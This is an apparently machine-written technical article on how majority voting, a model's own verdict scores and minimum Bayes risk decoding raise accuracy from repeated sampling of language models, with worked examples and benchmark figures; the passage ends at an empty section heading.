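# Majority voting and a model's own verdicts as sources of accuracy gains from repeated sampling

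## Drawing many answers and choosing one

Repeated sampling can make a language model's answers more accurate without changing the model. A program asks the model the same question many times and returns one of the answers. On questions with a definite right answer, such as problems in arithmetic or programming, the returned answer is often more reliable than a single attempt. The program can choose the most common answer, or it can ask the model whether its answers are right and choose based on the replies. Either method can raise accuracy, but the first depends on how often the model gives each answer, while the second depends on how well it judges its answers. A higher score alone is not enough to determine what the model can do.

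Sampled answers to the same question vary because a language model's tokens are picked at random. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Random sampling picks the next token according to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about three draws out of ten. The user can make the probabilities more or less even by setting a number T, called the temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With three tokens at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so gives the same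 text every time.

Greedy decoding does not always find the most likely complete answer, because the most likely token at one step may lead to a poor continuation, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. At a temperature of 1, sampling token by token draws each complete text with exactly the probability that the model gives it. A sample is one complete answer drawn token by token.

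### What a pool contains

The N samples drawn for one question form its candidate pool. Single-sample accuracy is the chance that one sample is correct, averaged over questions; benchmark tables often list it as pass@1. Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of questions whose pool contains at least one correct answer. If each sample for a question is correct with probability p and the draws are independent, the pool contains a correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.05, that probability is 56% with 16 samples and more than 99% with 100.

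In practice researchers draw N samples for each question, count the number C that are correct, and work out how often a random subset of k samples would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over questions of } \left(1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)$$

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the measure and this unbiased estimator to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used the estimator to track coverage up to 10,000 samples per question. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style math problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% coverage with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000.

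Coverage figures like these are easy to overrate, because someone who guesses blindly at a four-option question sixteen times will pick the right option at least once in 99% of cases. Coverage is the highest accuracy that choosing from the pool can reach. The useful quantity is headroom, which is coverage minus single-sample accuracy, or the most that choosing can add. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, drew sixteen samples for each of 441 hard geometry problems and found a single-sample accuracy of 24.17% and a coverage of 68.93%, which leaves 44.8 points of headroom. Majority voting reached 33.56%, a gain of 9.4 of those points.

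Headroom can also be very small. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, drew five answers to each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. In 87.54% of the pools, all five answers were the same letter, and even a perfect choice would have added only 3.03 points to the accuracy of the first sample.

All these measures count an answer as correct if it matches the key, even if the reasoning behind it is faulty. Yue and Qu had a second model, GPT-5.4, check the derivations behind 195 correct answers without telling it that the answers were correct, and it accepted only 12. These were selected solutions to hard problems, and about 12% of the rejections depended on facts that the written description didn't specify, so the result is a poor guide to easier problems. Brown and colleagues themselves read 105 solutions to grade-school problems that had reached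 the correct answer, and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them.

### One pool, four ways of choosing

A selection rule turns a pool of candidates into one answer. Suppose the question is what a coat cost before a 20% discount brought its price down to 80 euros. The right answer is 100, since 80% of 100 is 80. A common mistake is to add 20% of 80 and get 96. The last column of the invented pool below holds a verdict, the model's explicit evaluation of a candidate it is shown. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one simple form: show the model the question and one candidate, ask "Is the answer correct? (Yes/No)", and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

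| Sample | Working | Final answer | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds 20% of 80 to 80 | 96 | 0.71 |
| 2 | divides 80 by 0.8 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 3 | adds 20% of 80 to 80 | 96 | 0.64 |
| 4 | multiplies 80 by 1.2 | 96 | 0.78 |
| 5 | takes another 20% off 80 | 64 | 0.12 |
| 6 | solves 0.8x = 80 | 100 | 0.91 |
| 7 | adds 16 to 80 | 96 | 0.69 |
| 8 | tries 100 and takes off 20 | 100 | 0.58 |

Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer, even if it has less than half the votes. Here 96 has four votes, 100 has three and 64 has one, so voting returns 96, which is wrong. Reranking by verdicts returns the candidate with the highest score, which here is sample 6, and it is right. A random choice from the pool is right three times in eight. A perfect selector, often called an oracle, uses the answer key to pick 100, so it is only useful for measurement when the answer is already known.

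Random choice is the baseline. Picking one of eight random samples at random is the same as drawing one sample, so over many questions its accuracy equals single-sample accuracy. On this question, random choice has a three-in-eight chance of being right, which leaves five eighths to gain. Reranking achieves the full gain, while voting picks a wrong answer and so does worse than random choice. A larger pool would not help voting if 96 really is the model's most likely answer. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which the right answer has probability 0.2 and two wrong ones have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. As the pool grows, coverage tends to one and the accuracy of voting tends to zero.

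Reranking's good result depends on the scores. If the model had given sample 4 a score of 0.95, reranking would have returned 96 as well. Reranking uses only the top score, so a single overconfident verdict on a wrong candidate is enough to make it return a wrong answer.

Real pools in which wrong answers outnumber the right one are easy to find. *ScaleDiag* (2026) studies models that must locate the point on a screen that an instruction refers to. A perfect selector with eight samples beat greedy decoding by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points across four models. When the pool contained a right location that greedy decoding had missed, that location often appeared only once or twice among the eight samples, so there was very little agreement for a voting rule to detect.

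### The claim under examination

In the example, the model mostly gave the wrong answer but scored the right one highest. This may suggest that the model judges answers better than it produces them. The argument for that conclusion has two parts.

Voting counts the generator's final answers, which requires only checking whether two answers are the same. If the answers 96, 100 and 64 were replaced with the letters A, B and C and the question were removed, the count would not change. A gain from voting therefore depends on how the model's right and wrong answers are distributed, and requires no ability to evaluate an answer.

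A gain from verdicts does seem to require some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, every candidate would be equally likely to rank first, and the chance of returning a right one would be the share of right ones in the pool, as Yue and Qu note when they set a random-ranking baseline for their own scoring model. Reranking would then do no better than a single sample. If it does better, the scores must correlate with correctness to some degree.

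Both halves can be disputed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, describes majority voting as a "weak verifier built from the model's own distribution", and *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists agreement among samples in the same column as reward models and compilers. This disagreement is partly about terminology, since voting does separate answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely, but it does so without examining any answer's merits. The objection to the other half is more serious. A model might give high scores to whatever answer it tends to produce, and its verdicts would then be an indirect vote. The relevant evidence about the model's judgment is therefore the verdict share, the part of a sampling gain that the verdicts supply and agreement among the samples does not.

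### The starting point of a gain

The measured gain from repeated sampling depends on the baseline. Some experiments use the average accuracy of a random sample and others use the accuracy of the greedy answer, and the two can differ widely. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared them on several benchmarks in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, sampling at a temperature of 1. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 83.5% with greedy decoding and 72.0% on average over 128 samples. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and 31.8% on average when sampling. For GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K, the difference was under one percentage point.

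Suppose that voting brought the Qwen model to 85% on GSM8K. The gain would be 13 points over the average sample but only 1.5 points over greedy decoding, so most of the 13 points would be a recovery of accuracy lost to random sampling. *Control the Temperature* (2025) defines this loss for a single token. The sampling risk at a given point in a text is the average accuracy lost by drawing the next token at random and then continuing greedily, compared with continuing greedily throughout.

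Song and colleagues print a question that shows the effect at its most extreme. A boy has signed up for ten karate classes for 60 dollars, and his parents will not pay again if the cost comes to more than 10 dollars per class attended. How many can he miss? Greedy decoding gave the right answer, 4, while 89% of 128 samples were wrong. But the greedy answer seems to be right by luck, since the solution subtracts a price of 6 dollars from 10 and treats the result as a number of classes. The example is therefore better evidence of how far the two baselines can diverge than of sound reasoning under greedy decoding.

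Greedy decoding is usually the stricter baseline. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), which covers questions about images, it beat the best random method by more than the run-to-run variation in 24 of 27 settings. But the exceptions can be large. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a model that searches a code repository for the files relevant to a task. Greedy decoding found the right files at a rate of 0.11, while one random draw at a temperature of 0.9 found them at a rate of 0.31. The greedy version usually declined to name any files, committing to a result in 21% of tasks, compared with 72% for sampling. Measuring the gain from voting against the greedy score in this case would credit voting with an improvement that a single random draw already provides.

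*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues that greedy decoding misrepresents a model's reasoning, because it follows one brittle path and misses correct solutions that sampling would find. Sampling does find such solutions. In Yue and Qu's tests, a base Qwen2.5-7B model solved 51.81% of their easier geometry problems with greedy decoding, and sixteen samples contained the right answer for 79.03% of the problems it had missed. The second figure measures coverage, however, and a user benefits from it only if some rule can pick out the correct samples.

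The average accuracy of a random sample is the more convenient baseline for dividing a gain between agreement and verdicts, because it is the accuracy expected from choosing from the same pool with no information. Comparing against greedy decoding shows whether the extra samples were worth drawing. The random baseline can also mislead when models are compared. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that a fixed temperature does not make different models equally random. A model with flatter probabilities can score lower on single samples even when its greedy answers are just as good, and voting would then appear to help that model more. Reporting both baselines lets the reader see how much of a gain comes from these lower single-sample scores.

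### Evidence from outside the model

A verdict is the model's own only if it depends solely on the model, the question and the candidate answers. Many successful selection rules also use other information. A trained reward model learns to score answers from examples labelled by people or an answer key, so its scores draw on those labels. A second model adds information from its own training. Unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, add facts about the task, and program execution adds facts about what the code does.

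The boundary is easy to miss when the scorer and the generator start from the same base model, as both did in Yue and Qu's work with Qwen2.5-7B. Returning the top-scored candidate gave 36.51% on the hard problems, about three points above voting. But the scorer had first trained on 31,701 solutions labelled right or wrong by comparison with the answer key, so the gain cannot count as the untrained model's judgment. Voting can cross the boundary too, even though it only counts answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes a majority over several independently trained models, so its count includes answers that the original model never produced.

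Hu's results on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, show how much outside evidence can matter. Every selection rule chose from the same five candidates. The first sample was correct in 72.33% of cases, and a perfect selector would have reached 84.07%. Asking a model from the generator's own family to pick the best candidate gave 75.83%. Using the example tests that come with each problem raised accuracy to 80.47%. That is a gain of 8.14 points over the first sample, more than double the 3.50 points from model-based selection, so attributing it to the model's judgment would overstate what model-based selection achieved.

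Tests that the model writes are a borderline case. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) has the model generate both candidate programs and tests, and a computer then runs every program on every test. The programs' actual outputs are outside evidence, but the expected outputs are the model's own opinion, which can be wrong in the same way as the program. In Hu's experiment, model-written tests agreed with the official labels on 53.05% of candidates, compared with 92.98% for the tests supplied with the problems, and the model-written tests raised accuracy to 75.03%. Execution and the model's expectations both contribute to that gain, so it does not measure the effect of the model's verdicts alone.

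## How majority voting raises accuracy

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed majority voting, under the name self-consistency, as a replacement for greedy decoding on questions with a fixed final answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a prompt that contains a few worked examples, including their reasoning, and then the new question. For arithmetic the researchers wrote eight examples.
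2. Sample a complete answer from the model many times at a temperature above zero.
3. Take the final answer from each sample, usually whatever follows the words "The answer is", and ignore the reasoning.
4. Count the identical final answers and return the most frequent one.

If the final answers are $a_1, \ldots, a_N$, the rule returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

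where the bracket counts 1 when sample i ended in the answer a and 0 otherwise.

Voting ignores the reasoning, which matters because many different texts can end in the same answer. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find how far Henry rode between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a large Google model, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One random sample calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25. These two solutions share little wording, but both count as votes for 25. Suppose one text with probability 0.10 leads to 40, and thirty other texts with probability 0.01 each lead to 25. The most likely text is then wrong, but the most likely answer is right, with a total probability of 0.30. Voting estimates these totals,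 which greedy decoding ignores.

On GSM8K, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Greedy decoding is usually a stricter baseline than a single random sample. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the smaller UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one random sample and 25.3% with a vote over ten samples. The vote gained 5.6 points over a random sample but only 1.7 over greedy decoding, and the smaller gain could be noise because the standard deviation between runs was about two points.

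These gains came from agreement among final answers, and the model's own probabilities contributed almost nothing. Weighting each PaLM vote by the length-adjusted probability of its text gave 74.1% on GSM8K, slightly below an unweighted vote, because the model assigned nearly equal probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. With an early GPT-3 model, Wang and colleagues also tried returning the single most probable sample, which gained much less than voting. Because voting depends on agreement, it works only for answers that a program can compare for equality. This makes it the special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding in which two answers are either identical or have nothing in common.

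### The most probable answer wins

For a given question, the model and its sampling settings determine the probability of each possible final answer. As the number of samples N grows, the share of samples that end in a given answer approaches that answer's probability, by the law of large numbers, so the most frequent answer in a large enough pool is the most probable one. With unlimited samples, voting is right on exactly those questions whose most probable answer is correct, provided there is no tie for first place. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove this and call the share of such questions the modal-hit rate. With unlimited samples, voting can gain at most the modal-hit rate minus single-sample accuracy.

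Two invented questions show how much the accuracy of voting depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. In both, the correct answer has probability 0.35. The first question has three wrong answers, with probabilities 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, and the second has two, with probabilities 0.45 and 0.20. The table gives the chance that voting picks the correct answer, with ties broken at random and a normal approximation used for the two larger pools.

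| Samples | Wrong answers at 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 | Wrong answers at 0.45, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | about 89% | about 13% |
| 400 | over 99% | about 1% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% |

Single-sample accuracy is 35% on both questions, so we can't use it to predict which one voting will get right. On the first question, the errors are spread over several answers, each less common than the correct one. On the second, one wrong answer is more common than the correct one, so it wins the vote. Wang and colleagues explained their gains by hypothesizing that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Whether this is true depends on the questions and the model, and it is false for the second question.

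The table also shows that a close vote needs many samples to become reliable. The expected lead of the more probable answer grows in proportion to N, while the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of N. The number of samples needed for a given level of certainty is therefore roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap in probability between the two answers. Both questions have a gap of ten points, and even with a hundred samples the less probable answer has more than a one in ten chance of winning. If the gap were 40 points, about a sixteenth as many samples would give the same certainty.

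For this reason, a rule of thumb in Bay and Yearick's paper is too optimistic for close questions. They suggest that the number of samples a vote needs to settle is on the order of the effective number of answers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. That number is 3.8 and 2.7 for the two questions above, but neither vote is close to settled after four samples, because the effective number of answers depends little on the gap between the two most probable answers.

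With only two possible answers, the calculation is exact. If each sample is correct with probability p and N is odd, the vote is right when more than half of the samples are:

$$P(\text{vote is right}) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

For p = 0.6 and N = 5, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct samples are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is correct about 68% of the time. For p = 0.4, five votes lower the chance of a correct answer to about 32%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy stays at 50% for every odd N, even though voting changes the chance of a correct answer on every question.

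When samples give more than two different answers, the correct one can win without a majority, and this often happens in practice. Bay and Yearick analysed a public dataset in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, answered each of 500 MATH problems 256 times. Voting chose the correct answer on 45% of the problems, but the model was right in more than half of its samples on only 20% of them. More than half of voting's successes therefore came from problems where most samples were wrong but the wrong answers were scattered.

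### What correlation between samples means

A model that answers the same question sixteen times may make the same mistake sixteen times, which makes it tempting to count the samples as fewer than sixteen. Survey researchers make this kind of correction when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to be alike. Bay and Yearick derive it for repeated sampling. Score each of n samples 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, let s be the average score, and let r be the correlation between the scores of any two samples. The variance of the total score is then the sum of n variances of s(1 − s) and n(n − 1) covariances of rs(1 − s). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the fraction correct:

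$$\text{Var}(\text{fraction correct}) = \frac{s(1-s)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr]$$

Independent samples would have a variance of s(1 − s)/n. The correlated samples are therefore as informative about s as a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

At r = 0.2, the effective number of samples in a set of sixteen is 16/(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 4. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, or 5 here, however many samples the program draws.

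On any one question, these sixteen samples are independent votes, so together they are worth more than four. The correlation r describes pairs of samples across a whole benchmark. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. One sample on a randomly chosen question is correct half the time. If it is correct, the question is probably one of the easy ones, and a second sample is correct with probability 0.82, which gives r = 0.64. But once the question is fixed, the program draws both samples independently from the same distribution, so the result of the first does not change the probability that the second is correct.

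Bay and Yearick could check this with the 500-problem data set because it contains five separate runs. After they allowed for sampling noise, a problem's success rate barely differed between runs, and they estimated the correlation at about 0.0007 within a problem and about 0.40 across problems. Sixteen samples of one question are thus sixteen independent votes. They often agree on a wrong answer because every sample has the same high probability of giving it. In the example with r = 0.64, the effective sample size never exceeds 1.6, but a vote over sixteen samples is right on nearly all the easy questions and wrong on nearly all the hard ones.

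The effective sample size limits how precisely repeated sampling can measure a benchmark score. In the logs that Brown and colleagues released, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 across two Llama models and two math benchmarks. At those correlations, ten thousand samples of each problem give about as much information about the model's average accuracy on problems of that kind as two independent samples would. Adding problems is therefore a better way to get a more precise score than drawing more samples of each one.

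*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same formula to votes and also pools the correlation over questions. A pooled correlation can help predict the gain from voting, but for a different reason. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, explains it by comparing two benchmarks with the same single-sample accuracy. If that accuracy is 60%, for example, the model might be right 60% of the time on every question in one benchmark, so the correlation is zero and three votes raise accuracy to 64.8%. In the other, it might always be right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so the correlation is one and voting changes nothing. A high correlation therefore suggests that the model's samples disagree on few questions.

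Answers sampled for the same question can still depend on each other if the program does not draw them separately. Liu mentions feedback between calls and hidden state that a server reuses as possible causes. For example, if the model sees its first answer before it writes the second, the two answers are no longer independent votes.

### Where the gain levels off

Voting stops improving long before coverage does. In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing an answer on GSM8K and MATH: a plain vote, a vote weighted by a trained reward model, and the reward model's top choice. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method that improved most between 100 and 10,000 samples went from 40.50% to 41.41%, while coverage rose by more than 15 points. Voting levels off because the extra coverage comes from problems the model solves very rarely,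 and a few correct samples among thousands don't change the most common answer.

Bay and Yearick used the same logs to measure how much voting narrows the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a single-sample accuracy of 77%, voting levelled off at 87%, and coverage reached 100%, so voting gained 10 of the 23 available points. For the smaller Llama model on the 500 MATH problems, the figures were 27%, 45% and 88%. Voting gained 18 of 61 points, nearly all of them within the first 64 samples. The remaining 43 points come from problems where the pool contains the right answer but another answer has more votes. Selecting the right answer on these problems requires something other than the vote count, and the model's own verdicts are one candidate.

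Newer reasoning models can have much higher limits. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) sampled at least 80 answers per problem from eleven open-weight models and used them to estimate the accuracy of voting with unlimited samples. On AIME2025, a set of 30 competition problems with whole-number answers, the limit was 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. These estimates come from finite pools, so a problem with two almost equally common answers could be counted as either right or wrong. Komiyama and colleagues also removed answers their program could not read, which favoured some weaker models.

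For GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy kept rising between about 10 and 100 samples on all four benchmarks tested. Bay and Yearick's general advice that a vote settles "within a few dozen draws" may therefore set too low a limit for some models. Combining votes from the two models gave 93.3% accuracy on AIME2025, one more problem than GPT-OSS-20B solved alone, though the second model's votes are evidence from outside GPT-OSS-20B.

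Majority voting needs fewer samples to approach its accuracy limit if the program decides how many to draw for each question. After every sample, the algorithm in Komiyama and colleagues' paper estimates how strongly the counts support the current leader as the most probable answer. It stops when the support passes a threshold or when it reaches a maximum number of samples. Three identical answers may be enough, while a split vote leads to more sampling. On MATH500 with GPT-OSS-20B, an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed vote of ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed vote of a hundred. If the threshold and the maximum both grow without bound, the algorithm is certain to return the most probable answer, whether or not it is correct, so the method does not raise the accuracy limit.

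### Questions that voting makes worse

Voting can reduce accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Single-sample accuracy | Accuracy of 64 votes | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
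| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

The averages rise because the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. If the correct answer is not the most probable one, its probability is below one half, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. If the correct answer is the most probable of four options, its probability is above one quarter, so voting can raise accuracy by up to 75 points. For the two models, the largest losses that Bahuguna measured were 47 and 46 points and the largest gains were 66 and 70, all within these limits.

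The share of harmed questions also counts every loss equally, however small. A question that the model answers correctly 2% of the time counts as harmed if voting lowers that to zero, but a user would hardly notice. The result is still evidence against expecting voting to be safe on hard questions. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside to confirm the pattern, voting left Qwen's accuracy unchanged at 31.8%. The Llama result is weaker evidence because Llama's single-sample accuracy is close to the 25% that guessing would give. Both models are small and were not trained as reasoning models, and the benchmark's wrong options are designed to look plausible, so the rate of harm may be much lower with other models or benchmarks.

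A large vote margin is good evidence that an answer is the model's most probable one, but on hard questions that answer is often wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. On GPQA Diamond, agreement was a much less reliable sign of accuracy. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly below its accuracy on questions with the least agreement. Bahuguna also tried drawing eight samples first, accepting the leading answer if it had at least 75% of them, and otherwise voting over 64. Qwen's accuracy was then 36.8%, almost the same as with the full vote on every question, and the average number of samples fell to about 40.

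Questions with known answers give a better warning. For decisions with two possible answers, Liu shows that two samples per validation question are enough to bound the accuracy of any number of votes. Three votes are certain to beat one if pairs with exactly one correct sample are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Suppose both samples are right on 68% of questions, one is right on 24%, and neither is right on 8%. Single-sample accuracy is 80%, and three votes must help because 24 is more than twice 8. Their accuracy would be between 82.4% and 88.4%, ignoring sampling error from the limited validation set. In tests on two sets of yes-or-no judgments about pairs of texts, the method established gains of more than half a percentage point on held-out questions.

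The same figures are consistent with an accuracy of anywhere from 69% to 100% for a very large vote, so a validation result that justifies three votes doesn't justify a hundred. The low end occurs if the model is right slightly less than half the time on about 31% of the questions and about 93% of the time on the others. Three votes then reach about 84%, because they raise accuracy on the easier questions and barely lower it on the close ones. With enough votes, the model gets all the close questions wrong, and accuracy falls to 69%, which is 11 points below a single sample.

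## Minimum Bayes risk decoding for answers that cannot be counted

Thirty translations of one sentence may all use different words, and a vote among them would end in a thirty-way tie. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding deals with such answers by measuring how similar they are. A program compares each candidate with every other sample and returns the candidate with the highest average similarity:

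$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

The utility function u takes a candidate and another sample and returns a number, which is higher the better the candidate matches that sample.

The name comes from decision theory, where the risk of a choice is its expected error. If the other samples were representative of the answers that might be right, a candidate's average utility would estimate its score against the right answer, and the candidate with the highest average would have the lowest risk. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, trace the method's use in parsing and speech recognition back to the 1990s.

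### Voting as a special case

Bertsch and colleagues show that majority voting is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 if two samples end in the same final answer and 0 otherwise. In the earlier pool of eight answers about the price of a coat, each of the four 96s matches three of the seven other samples, so its average utility is 3/7. Each 100 averages 2/7, and the 64 averages zero. MBR decoding therefore returns 96, as voting does. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) prove in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* that, in general, the most frequent answer has the lowest risk under this exact-match utility. That risk equals the share of samples that gave a different answer, which is one half for the coat.

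Exact match is no use for free text because it treats a paraphrase and a contradiction as equally different. Suppose rain put an end to a football match, and a model gives three explanations:

- A: Heavy rain stopped the game.
- B: The match was rained off.
- C: Heavy snow stopped the match.

No two sentences are identical, so a vote ends in a tie. A simple utility is the number of words that two sentences share, divided by five, the number of words in each sentence.

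| Candidate | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.50 |

MBR decoding returns C, which gives snow as the cause, even though the other two samples give rain. C shares phrases with both A and B, while A and B share only the word "the". A utility that compares meaning instead of wording might give 0.9 to the pair A and B, 0.3 to A and C, and 0.2 to B and C. The averages would then be 0.60 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.25 for C, so MBR decoding would return A.

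### Why agreement helps with free text

An answer that resembles none of the others may be much better or much worse than the rest. MBR decoding avoids such outliers, so it filters out bad answers but sometimes passes over an excellent one. This works well if good answers tend to resemble one another and bad answers tend to differ. Voting depends on a similar condition, but it counts only identical answers, while a softer utility also gives credit for partial similarity. Bertsch and colleagues show that when the utility is word overlap, MBR decoding roughly looks for the most common mix of words instead of the most common text.

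MBR decoding also shares the limit of voting, because a larger pool only brings the choice closer to the answer that agrees best with the model's own distribution. Tomov and colleagues derive a lower bound on the samples' average error from their spread, measured as the smallest average distance from the samples to any possible answer. The right answer is one of the possible answers, so its average distance from the samples must be at least this large. Widely scattered samples are therefore far from the right answer on average, but samples that agree closely may all contain the same mistake.

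For some kinds of answer, the best choice need not be one of the samples. Suppose a question asks which oceans border the United States, and three samples answer "Pacific and Atlantic", "Pacific and Arctic" and "Atlantic and Arctic". If the distance between two answers is the number of oceans on which they differ, Tomov and colleagues show that the best choice is to keep every ocean that at least half of the samples list. The combined answer contains all three oceans and is correct, although none of the samples was. Coverage therefore does not limit the accuracy of a rule that can build a new answer.

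### How the utility defines agreement

Bertsch and colleagues compared three utilities on summaries of news articles. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between two texts. BERTScore compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each word in its context. This lets it match words with related meanings. BEER is a metric for machine translation. For each article, the researchers drew 30 candidate summaries and compared them with 30 further samples.

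Graded against reference summaries, greedy decoding scored 43.98 on ROUGE-1 and 88.04 on BERTScore. MBR decoding scored 46.89 and 88.41 with ROUGE-1 as the utility, and 46.04 and 88.68 with BERTScore. Each metric gave the best result when it was also the grader, so part of the gain in those cases comes from choosing summaries with the same metric that graded them. Using BEER, which was not one of the graders, still raised the scores to 46.31 and 88.38, which is better evidence that agreement among the samples improved the summaries.

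MBR decoding can also return answers with errors that the utility overlooks, because those answers still score well on agreement with the other samples. With BLEU, an older measure of shared word sequences, it tends to choose translations that are too short. With COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations, it makes more mistakes in names and numbers because COMET is not very sensitive to them.

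### MBR decoding and reranking in translation

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of agreement and direct scoring. It used COMET as the utility for MBR decoding. For reranking, it used COMET-QE, a version of COMET that scores a translation against its source sentence without a reference translation. It also tested a tuned reranker, which combined four reference-free metrics with the generator's own probability, using weights set to maximize COMET on separate data. Human raters scored the translations from 1 to 5. The baseline was beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step and returns the most probable complete one it finds.

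| Method | English–German, large model | English–Russian, large model | English–German, small model | English–French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |

Reranking with COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score in all four tests but lowered human ratings in all four, though by only 0.01 in one. Picking the top-scoring candidate out of many favours translations whose faults the metric does not detect. Human raters scored MBR decoding higher than COMET-QE reranking in every test. But tuned reranking matched or beat MBR decoding in three of the four, and experts who counted errors in the large models' translations also rated tuned reranking higher. The results therefore do not show that agreement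 is better than direct scoring in general. The rerankers also had 200 candidates to choose from, while MBR decoding had 50 because comparing every pair takes a lot of computation.

The generators in this experiment were dedicated translation models, and COMET and COMET-QE were both trained on human ratings that were not used to train the generators. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using outside evidence and does not measure how well a generator judges its own translations.

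In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) applied both rules to the same candidates, using updated versions of the two COMET metrics. They drew 1,024 translations of each sentence from three Qwen3 models and the translation model TowerPlus-2B, and asked which sentences benefit from more candidates, not which rule gives better translations. With TowerPlus-2B, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain after 128 candidates. For MBR decoding, the best sign that more samples would help was disagreement among the current candidates, measured by the utility itself. Similarly, extra samples change little in voting once the answers agree.

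The same signs predicted the gains from reranking less well, but the grading may explain part of the difference. COMET-22 was both the utility for MBR decoding and the final grader, while reranking used a different metric, CometKiwi-22. Because MBR decoding was graded by the same metric it used to choose translations, a higher score for it in this experiment would be weak evidence of better translations.

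### Language models as the utility

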